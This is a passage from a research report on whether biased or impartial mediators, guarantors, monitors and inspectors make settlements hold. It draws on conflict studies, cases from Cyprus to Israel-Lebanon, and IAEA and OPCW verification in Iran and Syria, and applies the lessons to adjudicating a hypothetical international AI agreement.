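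In real disputes, the distortion can make mediators look better or worse than they are. Gartner and Premack (2014) describe regional organisations as inherently biased because their members have interests in a neighbour's war. Governments and rebels therefore turn to them only when fighting is costly, victory is unlikely and few alternatives remain. Shared culture and long-term interests may make these organisations good mediators, but their cases are so hard that this doesn't show in their success rate.

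Allard Duursma compared African and non-African mediators in Africa's civil wars. The African mediators reached settlements more often, and their settlements lasted longer. He attributes this to the parties seeing them as legitimate, since they usually had less money and military force to offer than outsiders.

Mediators from inside the country, such as religious leaders, may instead look more effective than they are. Svensson finds that they raise the chance of a settlement but tend to take on the easiest conflicts. Correcting for the difficulty of cases would therefore make regional organisations look better and insiders look worse.

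Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to step in. The argument depends on his claim that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, but his evidence for this is qualitative, so it does not overturn Svensson's figures. If he is right, the average record of mediation understates what a well-chosen mediator could do, because less effective mediators are the ones who tend to step in. The parties to an AI agreement could avoid this problem by appointing an adjudicator before any dispute arises, instead of relying on whoever volunteers.

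Studies of accepted mediators leave out those whom the disputants rejected. If real disputants reject strongly biased mediators, as they do in the model in *Biased Mediation*, such a study could find no harm from bias simply because nobody accepted the most biased ones. That finding might not hold for an inspectorate that A and B cannot dismiss.

Guarantors select their cases too. Dwyer's study of guarantees from 1989 to 2014 found that an outsider is more likely to give one if it believes the two sides would rather settle than fight. Some of the difference between Walter's six successes out of six and two out of eleven is therefore probably due to governments and rebels who already wanted peace. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the sides in the eleven cases had also negotiated in apparent good faith.

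An experiment can avoid this problem because the researcher decides who faces the third party. Pollack Peacebuilding, a conflict-resolution company, summarises one in which participants dealt with partners from other groups, including Tuaregs, and some participants faced fines from UN peacekeepers. The UN's involvement made people with low trust more willing to cooperate but had no such effect on people with high trust. That fits the theory that enforcement matters most where trust is missing. But the participants were individuals facing a small penalty, and the United States or China would be harder to fine.

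### What counts as bias, and as success

Researchers who agree on the cases may still disagree about which mediators were biased, because bias can be measured in different ways. China, which mediated in the talks over North Korea's nuclear programme, traded about $2 billion a year with North Korea and $300 billion with the United States, according to Crescenzi and colleagues. Measured by trade volume, China was biased towards the United States. But it was also North Korea's largest trading partner and had long given it military support, which would suggest a bias towards North Korea.

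Past support for one side, the measure Svensson uses, has a different drawback, because it can reflect a third party's influence as well as its preferences. Ogutcu Fu (2020), in *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements*, argues that states which intervened in a civil war continue to shape their ally's decisions afterwards. A biased mediator may therefore succeed because its ally depends on it, rather than because the ally thinks it is honest. An AI monitor that sympathised with A but had no influence over A's government would have the drawbacks of bias without that advantage.

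Svensson also counts a mediation effort as biased if any of the mediators is, so a team with one friend of each side counts as biased, although Menninga would call it balanced. Since nearly half of the efforts Menninga studied had several mediators, some of the apparent advantage of bias in Svensson's results could come from balance. The advice to A and B would then be to choose two third parties with opposite sympathies rather than one sympathetic third party.

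Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful settlement. Svensson's 2009 article judges mediators by the provisions in the agreement, because earlier research links those provisions to durable peace. A critic writing for E-International Relations objects that scholars who favour biased mediation define success too narrowly, almost solely as the ability to produce a deal. The objection seems fair up to a point, since a power-sharing clause is worth little if the government never shares power.

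How much guarantees mattered in Walter's cases depends on how success is defined. She names eight wars that ended in a lasting settlement and seven in which the sides signed a treaty that broke down within a year. If reaching an agreement counts as success, all six guaranteed negotiations succeeded, as did nine of the other eleven. Under her five-year test, all six still succeeded, but only two of the other eleven did. In these wars, guarantees made little difference to whether the sides reached an agreement but a great deal of difference to whether the peace lasted.

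An adjudicator of an AI agreement would start work after the parties had signed, so studies of whether peace lasts are more relevant than studies of whether parties sign. But studies of lasting peace mostly compare having a third party with having none, while studies that measure bias mostly look at whether the sides signed and what they agreed to.

The table sorts the main findings by the third party's role. Three of the seven findings rest on more than one dataset, and the datasets conflict on one of those three. They agree on the other two, which concern mediators with ties to both sides and the presence of peacekeepers. Peacekeepers are the closest thing to monitors in these statistics, but they often do much more than monitor.

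| Role | Finding | Evidence | More than one dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Biased mediators settle more disputes than neutral ones | Svensson: yes, if they favour the government. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*: generally no | Yes, but they conflict |
| Mediator | Ties to both sides make an agreement more likely | Menninga: civil wars, 1989–2005. *Leanings and Dealings*: international organisations, 1975–2004 | Yes |
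| Mediator | Biased mediators bring more power-sharing and outside guarantees | Svensson: 124 agreements, 1989–2004 | No |
| Guarantor | Guaranteed settlements are more likely to last five years | Walter: 41 civil wars, 1940–90; bias not measured | No |
| Monitor | Peace lasts longer when peacekeepers are present | Fortna: civil wars. *Interstate Peacekeeping*: wars between states | Yes, but for presence, not bias |
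| Arbitrator | Unbiased third parties arbitrate more often and are therefore more effective | Gent and Shannon: river, maritime and territorial claims | No |
| Arbitrator | Legal rulings ease lopsided concessions more than mediation does | Beardsley and Lo: claims between states | No |

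## How did partial and impartial guarantors behave in particular settlements?

Figures like these code each settlement on only a few variables, so they don't show whether a guarantor excused violations by its friends or withdrew once a violation had ended. This section examines both questions in five settlements. Their guarantors and monitors include neighbours with large armies, unarmed civilians from other continents, and a superpower allied to one of the parties.

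### Cyprus

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960 under a constitution that divided power between the Greek Cypriot majority and the Turkish Cypriot minority. Many Greek Cypriots had wanted the island to join Greece, but Turkey was determined to prevent this. The Treaty of Guarantee therefore barred Cyprus from uniting with any other state, and Greece, Turkey and Britain promised to protect its independence and constitution. Greece and Turkey each backed one of the two communities, while Britain kept two military bases on the island.

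Under Article IV of the *Treaty of Guarantee* (Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), the three guarantors must first consult one another after a breach. If they cannot agree on joint action, each may act alone "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty created. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes the same wording in its *Treaty Concerning The Establishment of The Republic of Cyprus*, so the later quarrel was not about the text. But Article IV names nobody to decide whether a breach has occurred, whether "action" includes an invasion, or when the old state of affairs has been restored.

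On 15 July 1974, Greek officers in the Cypriot National Guard overthrew President Makarios on behalf of the military junta in Athens and replaced him with Nikos Sampson, who supported union with Greece. Greece, one of the three guarantors, had now violated the settlement. Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London to propose joint action. Britain declined, and Turkish troops landed on 20 July. Turkey cited Article IV as its justification, according to Wikipedia's *Treaty of Guarantee (1960)*.

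Up to this point, Turkey could plausibly claim to be enforcing the treaty. There had been a real breach, Turkey had consulted Britain, and within days both Sampson and the junta had fallen. But on 14 August, after talks in Geneva broke down, Turkey attacked again and came to control more than a third of the island. Its defenders can point out that power-sharing had collapsed in 1963, which badly harmed the Turkish Cypriots, so removing Sampson did not restore the 1960 arrangement. But partition did not restore it either, and Turkish troops were still on the island half a century later.

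A guarantor uses a guarantee as a pretext when it cites a violation to pursue a goal that remedying the violation does not require. Turkey wanted more than the end of the coup because it was biased. Article IV let it claim a legal right to act alone, and neither Greece nor Britain was prepared to fight to stop it.

Britain had troops on the island and the same right to act, but it did not act against the coup. Its main interest was in the bases, which the coup did not threaten. Walter's condition that a guarantor needs a self-interest in keeping its promise must therefore mean an interest in the thing guaranteed, not just a general interest in the country.

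### Abkhazia and South Ossetia

When the Soviet Union broke up, Abkhazia and South Ossetia fought to leave Georgia, with help from Russia or from fighters based there. A 1992 ceasefire put Russian, Georgian and Ossetian troops into South Ossetia under Russian command. The commission that supervised them consisted of Georgia, Russia, the Russian republic of North Ossetia and the South Ossetian separatists. From 1994, the peacekeepers in Abkhazia served under the flag of a group of former Soviet states but were in practice Russian. Observers from outside the region could patrol and report but not give orders.

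Russia paid its own peacekeepers in Abkhazia and South Ossetia and was also the separatists' patron. From 2002 it gave Russian passports to large numbers of people in both regions, whom it could later claim to be protecting. Georgia's parliament demanded in 2006 that the Russian peacekeepers leave, but they stayed. By then, Georgia had lost all faith in Russia as a third party and had no peaceful way to dismiss it.

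On the night of 7 August 2008, Georgian artillery attacked Tskhinvali, the South Ossetian capital. Russia sent in its army, drove the Georgians out and advanced well beyond South Ossetia. Later that month, it recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia as independent states.

Afterwards, on 2 December 2008, the Council of the European Union set up an impartial inquiry under a Swiss diplomat, Heidi Tagliavini. It published the *Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Conflict in Georgia* (2009) the following September. The inquiry held Georgia responsible for starting the hostilities but divided the blame for the conflict between the two sides, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. Georgia had said it was responding to a Russian invasion already under way. Tagliavini's team found this claim insufficiently substantiated, according to the news site Civil.ge, though it also pointed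 to years of provocations before the attack. It accepted that Russia could defend its peacekeepers if Georgian troops attacked them, but found that much of what Russia did next went far beyond defence.

Each government could quote the half of these findings that suited it and disliked the rest. In *The Still-Topical Tagliavini Report*, de Waal (2015) called the inquiry a bold and mostly successful attempt to deal with recent history. But the inquiry had no power to impose anything, and it reported a year after Russia had recognised the two regions. By then there was hardly any conduct left to change, so its lack of effect on the ground is weak evidence about whether impartial findings can change conduct.

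Russia's own motives explain why it tolerated the separatists' violations and went so far in 2008. Its much larger army across the border meant it could have invaded without any peacekeeping mandate, but the mandate gave it troops on the spot and, once they came under fire, a partly valid legal argument.

### Northern Ireland

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 created a government in which unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, share power with nationalists. That government had broken down by late 2002. Unionists would not govern alongside Sinn Féin while the Irish Republican Army (IRA), the paramilitary group linked to that party, remained active. Neither side would have believed the other about whether the IRA was still active.

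The British and Irish governments created the Independent Monitoring Commission by a treaty that took effect on 7 January 2004. According to the Independent Monitoring Commission (2010), legislation in both countries made it an independent body in international law. It reported on paramilitary groups and on Britain's promised reduction of its security measures, so it judged one of the governments that paid for it. It also heard claims that a party in the Northern Ireland Assembly had broken its commitments.

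The commission had four members and produced 26 reports (BBC News, *Independent Monitoring Commission submits final report*, 2011). One member had led a cross-community political party in Northern Ireland, and the others had held senior posts in London's police, the Irish justice ministry and the CIA. The commission relied heavily on police and intelligence information that it could not publish. It could recommend penalties but not impose them.

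In their first report, in April 2004, the commissioners said the IRA and several loyalist groups were still active, and recommended financial penalties against Sinn Féin and a small loyalist party. The British government withdrew both parties' Assembly grants for a year. In February 2005 the commissioners blamed the IRA for a £26.5 million bank robbery in Belfast. They said they would have recommended excluding Sinn Féin from office if there had been a working Assembly. The party lost more public money instead.

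Sinn Féin never accepted the commission. When the commission closed, the republican newspaper An Phoblacht quoted a Sinn Féin politician as saying that it had existed only to give "political cover for anti-republican unionism" (*Monitoring Commission will not be missed as final report heralds closure*, 2011). Republicans also objected, correctly, that the Good Friday Agreement contained no such body, since the two governments added it after the parties had signed.

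But unionists most needed convincing. In October 2006 the commission found that the IRA's leadership had committed itself to politics and no longer wanted to return to violence. The main unionist party entered government with Sinn Féin the following May. Unionists presumably found the commissioners easier to believe because they had earlier blamed the IRA for the robbery, which fits Calvert's point about advice that goes against the adviser's known leaning. The commission doesn't deserve all the credit, because the IRA had already declared its armed campaign over in July 2005 and destroyed its weapons that autumn in front of a separate disarmament body.

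The British government had a large stake in the outcome and imposed the penalties, but it left the findings to people who did not depend on either community. The separation was imperfect because the government also supplied much of the evidence.

### Aceh

The Free Aceh Movement (GAM) fought for almost thirty years to make Aceh, a province of Indonesia, independent. In August 2005 GAM and the Indonesian government signed a memorandum in Helsinki. GAM gave up its demand for independence and promised to disarm. The government promised an amnesty, a partial withdrawal of troops and police, and the right to form local political parties.

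The European Union and five South-East Asian states supplied the monitors for the Aceh Monitoring Mission, which began work on 15 September 2005, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*. The monitors were unarmed, and their own governments and the EU paid for them. Unusually for a monitor, the head of the mission, the Dutch diplomat Pieter Feith, could issue binding rulings on alleged violations and disputed amnesty cases after talking to both sides. If he failed to settle a dispute, the chairman of the Finnish organisation that had mediated the agreement would make the final decision.

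Some Indonesian legislators thought the mission had far too much power. The Jakarta Post (2005) quotes Sutradara Gintings complaining that it "also rules on disputes" and that nobody could veto its decisions. The Indonesian government had accepted these terms even though it was by far the stronger party.

GAM disarmed in four stages, and the government matched each one with a withdrawal of its forces. GAM owed 840 weapons and brought in 1,018, but the monitors rejected 178 as unfit to count. The government objected to 71 of those they accepted. Disputes like this could easily have ended an earlier truce, but these did not delay the schedule much. The monitors destroyed the weapons publicly so both sides could see what happened to them, and GAM had finished disarming by December.

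Aceh does not fit Walter's theory well, because the rebels gave up their guns without an outside army to protect them and the peace has lasted. The timing partly explains this outcome. The tsunami of December 2004 had killed well over 100,000 people in the province and brought in foreign aid workers and donors, a government offensive had weakened GAM, and Indonesia's new leaders wanted a settlement. The impartial mission had binding powers and did well, but both sides had strong reasons to keep their word, so its record does not show how Feith would have fared against a government that defied him.

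The mission left in December 2006, days after Aceh elected a former GAM member as governor. Some promises were still outstanding, including a human rights court for Aceh, which the government did not set up. With the mission gone, GAM no longer had anyone to ask for a ruling.

### The Israel-Lebanon ceasefire

Israel and Lebanon agreed in November 2024 to stop a war between Israel and Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese party and militia. Their commitments appear in an announcement attached to a letter from the French and US ambassadors to the UN (de Rivière and Thomas-Greenfield, 2024, *Letter dated 29 November 2024*). Israel would end offensive operations and withdraw within 60 days. Lebanon would prevent attacks on Israel and dismantle unauthorised military sites, beginning south of the Litani river.

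Under the announcement, a committee called the Mechanism would "monitor, verify, and assist in ensuring enforcement". The United States chairs it, France is a member, and the UN's peacekeeping force, UNIFIL, hosts it. Israel and Lebanon also take part and report alleged violations to it. But the announcement's 13 paragraphs don't give the Mechanism the power to rule on violations or penalise them, and they preserve both states' right of self-defence.

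The United States also gave Israel a private side letter. According to the Washington Institute, a US think tank, the letter allowed Israeli forces to respond to imminent threats and ceasefire violations in southern Lebanon at any time, and elsewhere if the Lebanese army failed to act. Leaked excerpts also provided for Israeli reconnaissance flights over Lebanon. The United States, as chair, had therefore promised one party in advance that it could act on its own judgement.

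Washington had agreed to Israeli reconnaissance flights that UNIFIL counted as violations, which helps to explain why the counts of violations are so far apart. Lebanon reported 4,229 Israeli violations by mid-November 2025, and Israel reported more than 1,900 by Hezbollah a month later, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 1701 (2006)* (2026). UNIFIL counted more than 10,000 Israeli air and ground violations in the first year, according to L'Orient Today's *UNIFIL says it has recorded over 10,000 Israeli air and ground violations* (2025). In the four months to 20 February 2026, it detected 3,091 violations of Lebanese airspace, or about 25 a day, nine-tenths of them by drones.

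UNIFIL's other findings for those four months also mostly implicate Israel. Its radars tracked 242 firings of rockets, mortars or shells from the Israeli side of the line and none in the other direction. But its patrols also found 73 unguarded arms caches in the area meant to be free of unauthorised weapons. By then Israeli operations had killed at least 134 civilians in Lebanon since the ceasefire began, according to the UN's human rights office, and nobody had reported casualties in Israel.

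The two sides also disagreed about what Lebanon had promised. *Reinforcing the Shaky Israel-Lebanon Ceasefire*, a July 2025 analysis by Wood and Wimmen for the International Crisis Group, describes Hezbollah cooperating with disarmament south of the Litani and refusing it elsewhere. Hezbollah argued that the clauses on troop deployments mention only the south. But the announcement also refers to disarming "all armed groups in Lebanon", and "starting with" the south implies that disarmament would continue elsewhere. Israel seems to have had the stronger case on this point, and Lebanon on withdrawal, but nobody had the authority to decide either dispute.

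The Mechanism did sometimes affect events. On 13 December 2025, Israel warned residents of Yanuh, a village in southern Lebanon, that it would strike a building there. The Lebanese army had already inspected the building in coordination with the Mechanism. While UNIFIL secured the perimeter, Lebanese soldiers searched it again and said they found no weapons. Israel suspended the strike. Five weeks later, Israel announced that it had killed Hezbollah's liaison officer in Yanuh. It alleged that the Lebanese army had told him about the inspection and that he had passed on the warning so that others could remove the weapons. No independent body ruled on whether the building had been free of weapons or the inspectors had tipped him off.

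US envoy Tom Barrack argued in July 2025 that the United States was not to blame for the truce's problems because it had given no security guarantees. Wood and Wimmen thought this view too narrow because the United States supports Israel heavily, raises money for Lebanon's army and chairs the committee. The United States had more influence over both parties than anyone else, but had not promised to use it.

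The Mechanism held no session between 7 January and 25 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *Forty-third semi-annual report of the Secretary-General to the Security Council* (2026). Civilian envoys from both sides had joined in December 2025 but soon stopped attending. Jadah reported in *Has the cease-fire 'mechanism' turned the page on civilian representation?* (2026) that Israel wanted a purely military committee in order to push Lebanon into direct talks.

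War resumed on 2 March, when Hezbollah fired on Israel after Israel had killed Iran's supreme leader. Israel responded with a large air and ground campaign, and Lebanon's health ministry counted 1,268 dead by the end of the month. Hezbollah also cited Israel's repeated attacks as a reason for firing, so the Mechanism's failures may have contributed. But a better committee in southern Lebanon probably could not have contained a war that had begun in Iran.

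After a new ceasefire took effect in April, two rival supervisors appeared. Qatar and Pakistan announced a "deconfliction cell" in June. According to Ben Ari's *Israel sidelined?* (2026), Iran said it would help supervise Lebanon through the cell, and Israel was not listed as a direct member. Days later, Israel, Lebanon and the United States signed a framework agreement. Just Security's *The Israel-Lebanon Framework Agreement* (2026) explains that Israel will withdraw in stages as Lebanon's army disarms Hezbollah, starting in two pilot zones. The United States leads the international verification effort, and UNIFIL has no role.

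A US official told the Washington Post that American troops would "call balls and strikes", like a baseball umpire, so that political leaders could press whichever side needed it. Naharnet's *US military to have 'direct role' in monitoring actions* (2026) adds that officers would report violations to the Trump administration, which can then act on the reports or ignore them.

In July the Lebanese army accused Israel of keeping its soldiers out of villages they were due to take over. In September Israel accused Hezbollah of drone attacks and storing weapons, on the same day that Lebanese state media reported that overnight Israeli strikes had killed 11 people (Naharnet, *Israel accuses Hezbollah of repeatedly violating ceasefire agreement*, 2026). Israeli aircraft were still hitting southern Lebanon on 30 November (Arab News, *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut*,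 2026). UNIFIL's final mandate ends on 31 December 2026, removing the only monitor that both publishes its own regular counts and has no ally among the parties.

### Stake, power, mandate and timing

| Settlement | Third party's stake | Who could rule on a violation | Who could punish one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Greece and Turkey each backed a community; Britain had bases | Each guarantor, for itself | Each guarantor, alone if need be |
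| Abkhazia and South Ossetia | Russia backed the separatists | Nobody independent | Russia |
| Northern Ireland | Both governments wanted an end to violence | The commission, without binding force | Mainly the British government |
| Aceh | Little beyond regional stability | The head of the mission, with binding force | Nobody outside, except by withholding aid |
| Israel-Lebanon | The United States is Israel's ally but also supports Lebanon's army | Nobody | The United States by pressure; Israel by air strikes |

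The two settlements that lasted were the only two with an independent person or body to make findings. Impartiality may have helped, but the IRA and GAM had also largely decided to stop fighting, while in the other three cases a much stronger state wanted something that the settlement denied it. Five cases are too few to tell which of these differences explains the outcomes.

Comparisons within a case are more informative, because the conflict stays the same and only the third party differs. In Lebanon, UNIFIL was impartial and had thousands of soldiers deployed, but it could not stop Israeli strikes or make Hezbollah disarm. The Mechanism, which had an American chair, was involved in an inspection that at least delayed an Israeli strike. Leverage seems to explain the difference. In Cyprus, Britain and Turkey had the same mandate but very different stakes, and only Turkey used the mandate.

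The best defence of partial guarantors is that they were sometimes the only ones willing to act, so the realistic alternative may be no guarantor at all. Without Turkey's intervention in Cyprus, Sampson might have stayed in power, since Greece had installed him and Britain, the third guarantor, had declined to intervene. No Western government wanted to send an army to the Caucasus in the early 1990s, and the Russian-led forces helped prevent large-scale fighting from resuming in South Ossetia for over a decade.

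However, this defence of partial guarantors concerns only who should act on a violation, and gives no reason to let the same state decide whether a violation has occurred or when it has been put right. In Northern Ireland, the British government had a stake in the settlement and the power to punish violations, but it still waited for someone else's finding on compliance.

Guarantors with a stake in the outcome enforced an agreement when they wanted what it required and the violator was not their friend, as Britain did when it penalised Sinn Féin and Turkey did in the first week of its intervention. They tolerated violations by their own allies, as Russia did with the separatists and the United States did with Israeli air strikes. They used enforcement as a pretext when they wanted more than compliance and could decide for themselves when to stop. Suppose an AI agreement let A cut off B's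 supply of chips until A was satisfied that B's hidden data centre had closed. A would gain from every extra month of the embargo, so it would have good reason never to say it was satisfied.

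## When have international inspectors been believed?

Some agreements rely on a permanent organisation to judge many countries' compliance under the same rules. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its parties to acquire nuclear weapons and requires them to accept the agency's safeguards. These include records of nuclear material, seals, cameras and inspections, and are meant to show that nobody is diverting uranium or plutonium to a bomb.

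### Inspectors report, governments vote

Under Article XII of the IAEA's statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state has not complied, it must call on that state to remedy the violation. It must also report the non-compliance to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

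The IAEA's inspectors and Director General may not take instructions from any government, but its Board consists of governments and decides by a simple majority of those present and voting. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the members elect the other 22 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The agency can withdraw its technical help and suspend a member's rights, but only the Security Council can impose UN sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

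Verdicts are rare. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance in the agency's history up to then.

### Iran's two verdicts

An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, and on 10 November 2003 the IAEA's Director General reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and facilities. The IAEA's Board took almost two more years to call these failures non-compliance. Its resolution of 24 September 2005, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, rests on the breaches in the 2003 report, so the delay was mostly political. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran in the meantime, and the Board withheld its finding while the talks seemed to be working.

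The IAEA Board passed the resolution on Iran by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Only Venezuela opposed it, while Russia and China abstained, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005). The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) said the split showed a lack of international consensus and blamed pressure from "certain powers". But the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and its finding had consequences because Russia and China, Iran's most powerful friends, did not block it and then voted for sanctions.

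The second verdict began with man-made uranium particles that inspectors found in 2019 and 2020 at three places Iran had never declared, according to the Director General's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). This time Russia and China voted against, along with Burkina Faso (Kyabram Free Press, *Big step as Iran found in breach of nuclear obligations*).

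The IAEA Board's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) found that Iran had failed to cooperate fully over undeclared material, and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Iran argued that the lack of evidence of diversion "reaffirms the peaceful nature" of its programme. AI inspectors turned away from a country's data centre could likewise prove only that they had been refused entry.

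Iran had set out its charge of bias nine days before the vote, in a document from its mission to the IAEA, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran objected that the agency relied on documents and photographs from Israel, which Iran accused of sabotaging its facilities and assassinating its nuclear scientists. It also said the Board had closed these matters in 2015.

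Israel's hostility is a good reason to distrust its documents, but inspectors collected the particles themselves. They did so after 2015, so the Board could not have ruled on that evidence in 2015. Iran's remaining explanation was that saboteurs had contaminated the sites. The charge of bias still has some merit, because a hostile state can influence where honest inspectors look. Israel's prime minister publicly named one of the three sites, Turquzabad, in 2018, before inspectors took samples there.

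### Losing access

Israel attacked Iran the day after the June 2025 vote, and the United States joined in nine days later. The finding did not cause the attack, since an operation of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare, but the timing badly damaged the agency's standing in Tehran. Rudaw reported that President Pezeshkian accused the Director General, Rafael Grossi, of bias and of failing to condemn the strikes explicitly, though Grossi had told the Board that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. A parliamentary committee later said "We do not trust the agency" and warned against letting it "pave the way again", Iran International reported.

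The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. (The Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA* says Iran expelled them on 4 July, but the agency doesn't describe it that way.) Some access then returned, and Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo on 9 September. By 11 November, Iran had counted 11 inspections since late August, according to Grossi's report for the IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). All were at undamaged sites.

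UN sanctions had meanwhile returned, and on 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand information about Iran's enriched uranium, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day, which *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) treats as a response to the vote. Inspectors who need the permission of the state they are judging may thus lose access because of a critical vote. The loss was not total, since by late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once except a power plant in early construction, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

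On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its work. Since then it has inspected only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. The agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade, at 440.9 kilograms in June 2025. Its own guidelines call for checking such material every month, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) acknowledges that the agency can no longer say how much there is or where it is. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared on the day of the June 2025 verdict. If a war kept AI inspectors out for a year, they would have the same difficulty accounting for chips, which B could have moved to another building.

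The Board had been obliged to report Iran to the Security Council since June 2025. The sponsors of the next resolution admitted in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the Board had put this off at five meetings in the hope that Iran would cooperate. On 9 September 2026 it reported Iran, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) notes that sanctions are unlikely to follow because Russia and China can veto them.

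The majority had grown from 19 to 23 votes since the June 2025 verdict, but the Board's membership changes every year, so persuasion may explain little of the increase. Russia and China opposed all four resolutions on Iran in that period.

By November the two sides disagreed even about why inspections had stopped. Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Najafi replied that this blamed the victim for the aggressor's acts (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions permit, but not under threat of attack. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and urged the agency to keep what it learns confidential (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear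 agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran has a legal duty to admit inspectors, as Grossi keeps saying, but it also has reason to fear that attackers would use a precise account of its surviving uranium to choose targets.

### Syria: what happened, and who did it

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces a convention that bans chemical weapons. Its members meet in a yearly conference and elect an Executive Council of 41 states. Its formal powers of entry are stronger than the IAEA's. Any member can request a challenge inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse, as Wasil and colleagues describe. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

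Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and promised to give up its chemical weapons. Reports of chlorine attacks soon followed. In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent a Fact-Finding Mission that could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but not who. This limit made the mission easier to accept for Syria, whose cooperation it needed, and for Syria's ally Russia.

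In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2235, which created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for mustard gas attacks. On 26 October 2017 it also held the government responsible for a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun that April. Part of the evidence was that impurities in the sarin matched those in the stockpile Syria had surrendered.

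Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town and had taken no samples at the airbase from which the aircraft supposedly came. Both points were true, but neither explains the impurities. Russia vetoed the Mechanism's renewal on 24 October, saying that it wanted to read the report first, and then vetoed two more drafts on 16 and 17 November. Nearly all the other members wanted the Mechanism to continue, and the votes were 11 to 2, 11 to 2 and 12 to 2, but it closed after the vetoes.

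The OPCW's members then bypassed the Security Council. At a special session of their conference on 27 June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify perpetrators. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71, and no member had a veto. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the majority had in effect rewritten the convention. The organisation had indeed not named culprits when Syria joined it. Irish republicans had made a similar complaint about the Independent Monitoring Commission.

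In April 2020 the new Investigation and Identification Team reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved, and Syria did not. On 21 April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office. No member had received this penalty before, but it did not reduce Syria's ability to fight its war.

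The fiercest dispute was over Douma, where an attack killed 43 people on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before inspectors had reached the town. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. The chemical had probably come from two cylinders found at separate buildings. The mission had no authority to say who was responsible. But the rebels had no aircraft, so anyone who accepted that the cylinders had been dropped from the air would also conclude that the government's side had dropped them.

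Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, had argued in an internal assessment, leaked in May 2019, that the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand. WikiLeaks later published an email in which a second inspector complained that a draft of the mission's interim report misrepresented the evidence. Russia and Syria took the leaks as proof that rebels had staged the attack, and José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, sided with the dissenters.

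An OPCW inquiry into the leaks, published in February 2020, found that Henderson had never belonged to the mission and had played only a minor supporting role. His colleague had not gone to Douma and had left the organisation before the mission did most of its analysis. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, stood by the mission's conclusions.

The OPCW's reply affects how much weight the two men's opinions deserve, but it does not show that Henderson's engineering was wrong. The Identification Team gave a better answer in January 2023. After consulting outside experts and examining the staging theory, it found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. If the OPCW had published Henderson's calculations beside the mission's own in 2019, other engineers could have compared them before the leak became a scandal.

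President Assad fell in December 2024. Three months later, the new foreign minister promised the Executive Council that Syria would destroy whatever remained of the old chemical weapons programme. The inspectors got more cooperation from the change of government than from a decade of findings.

### Iraq: inspectors on loan

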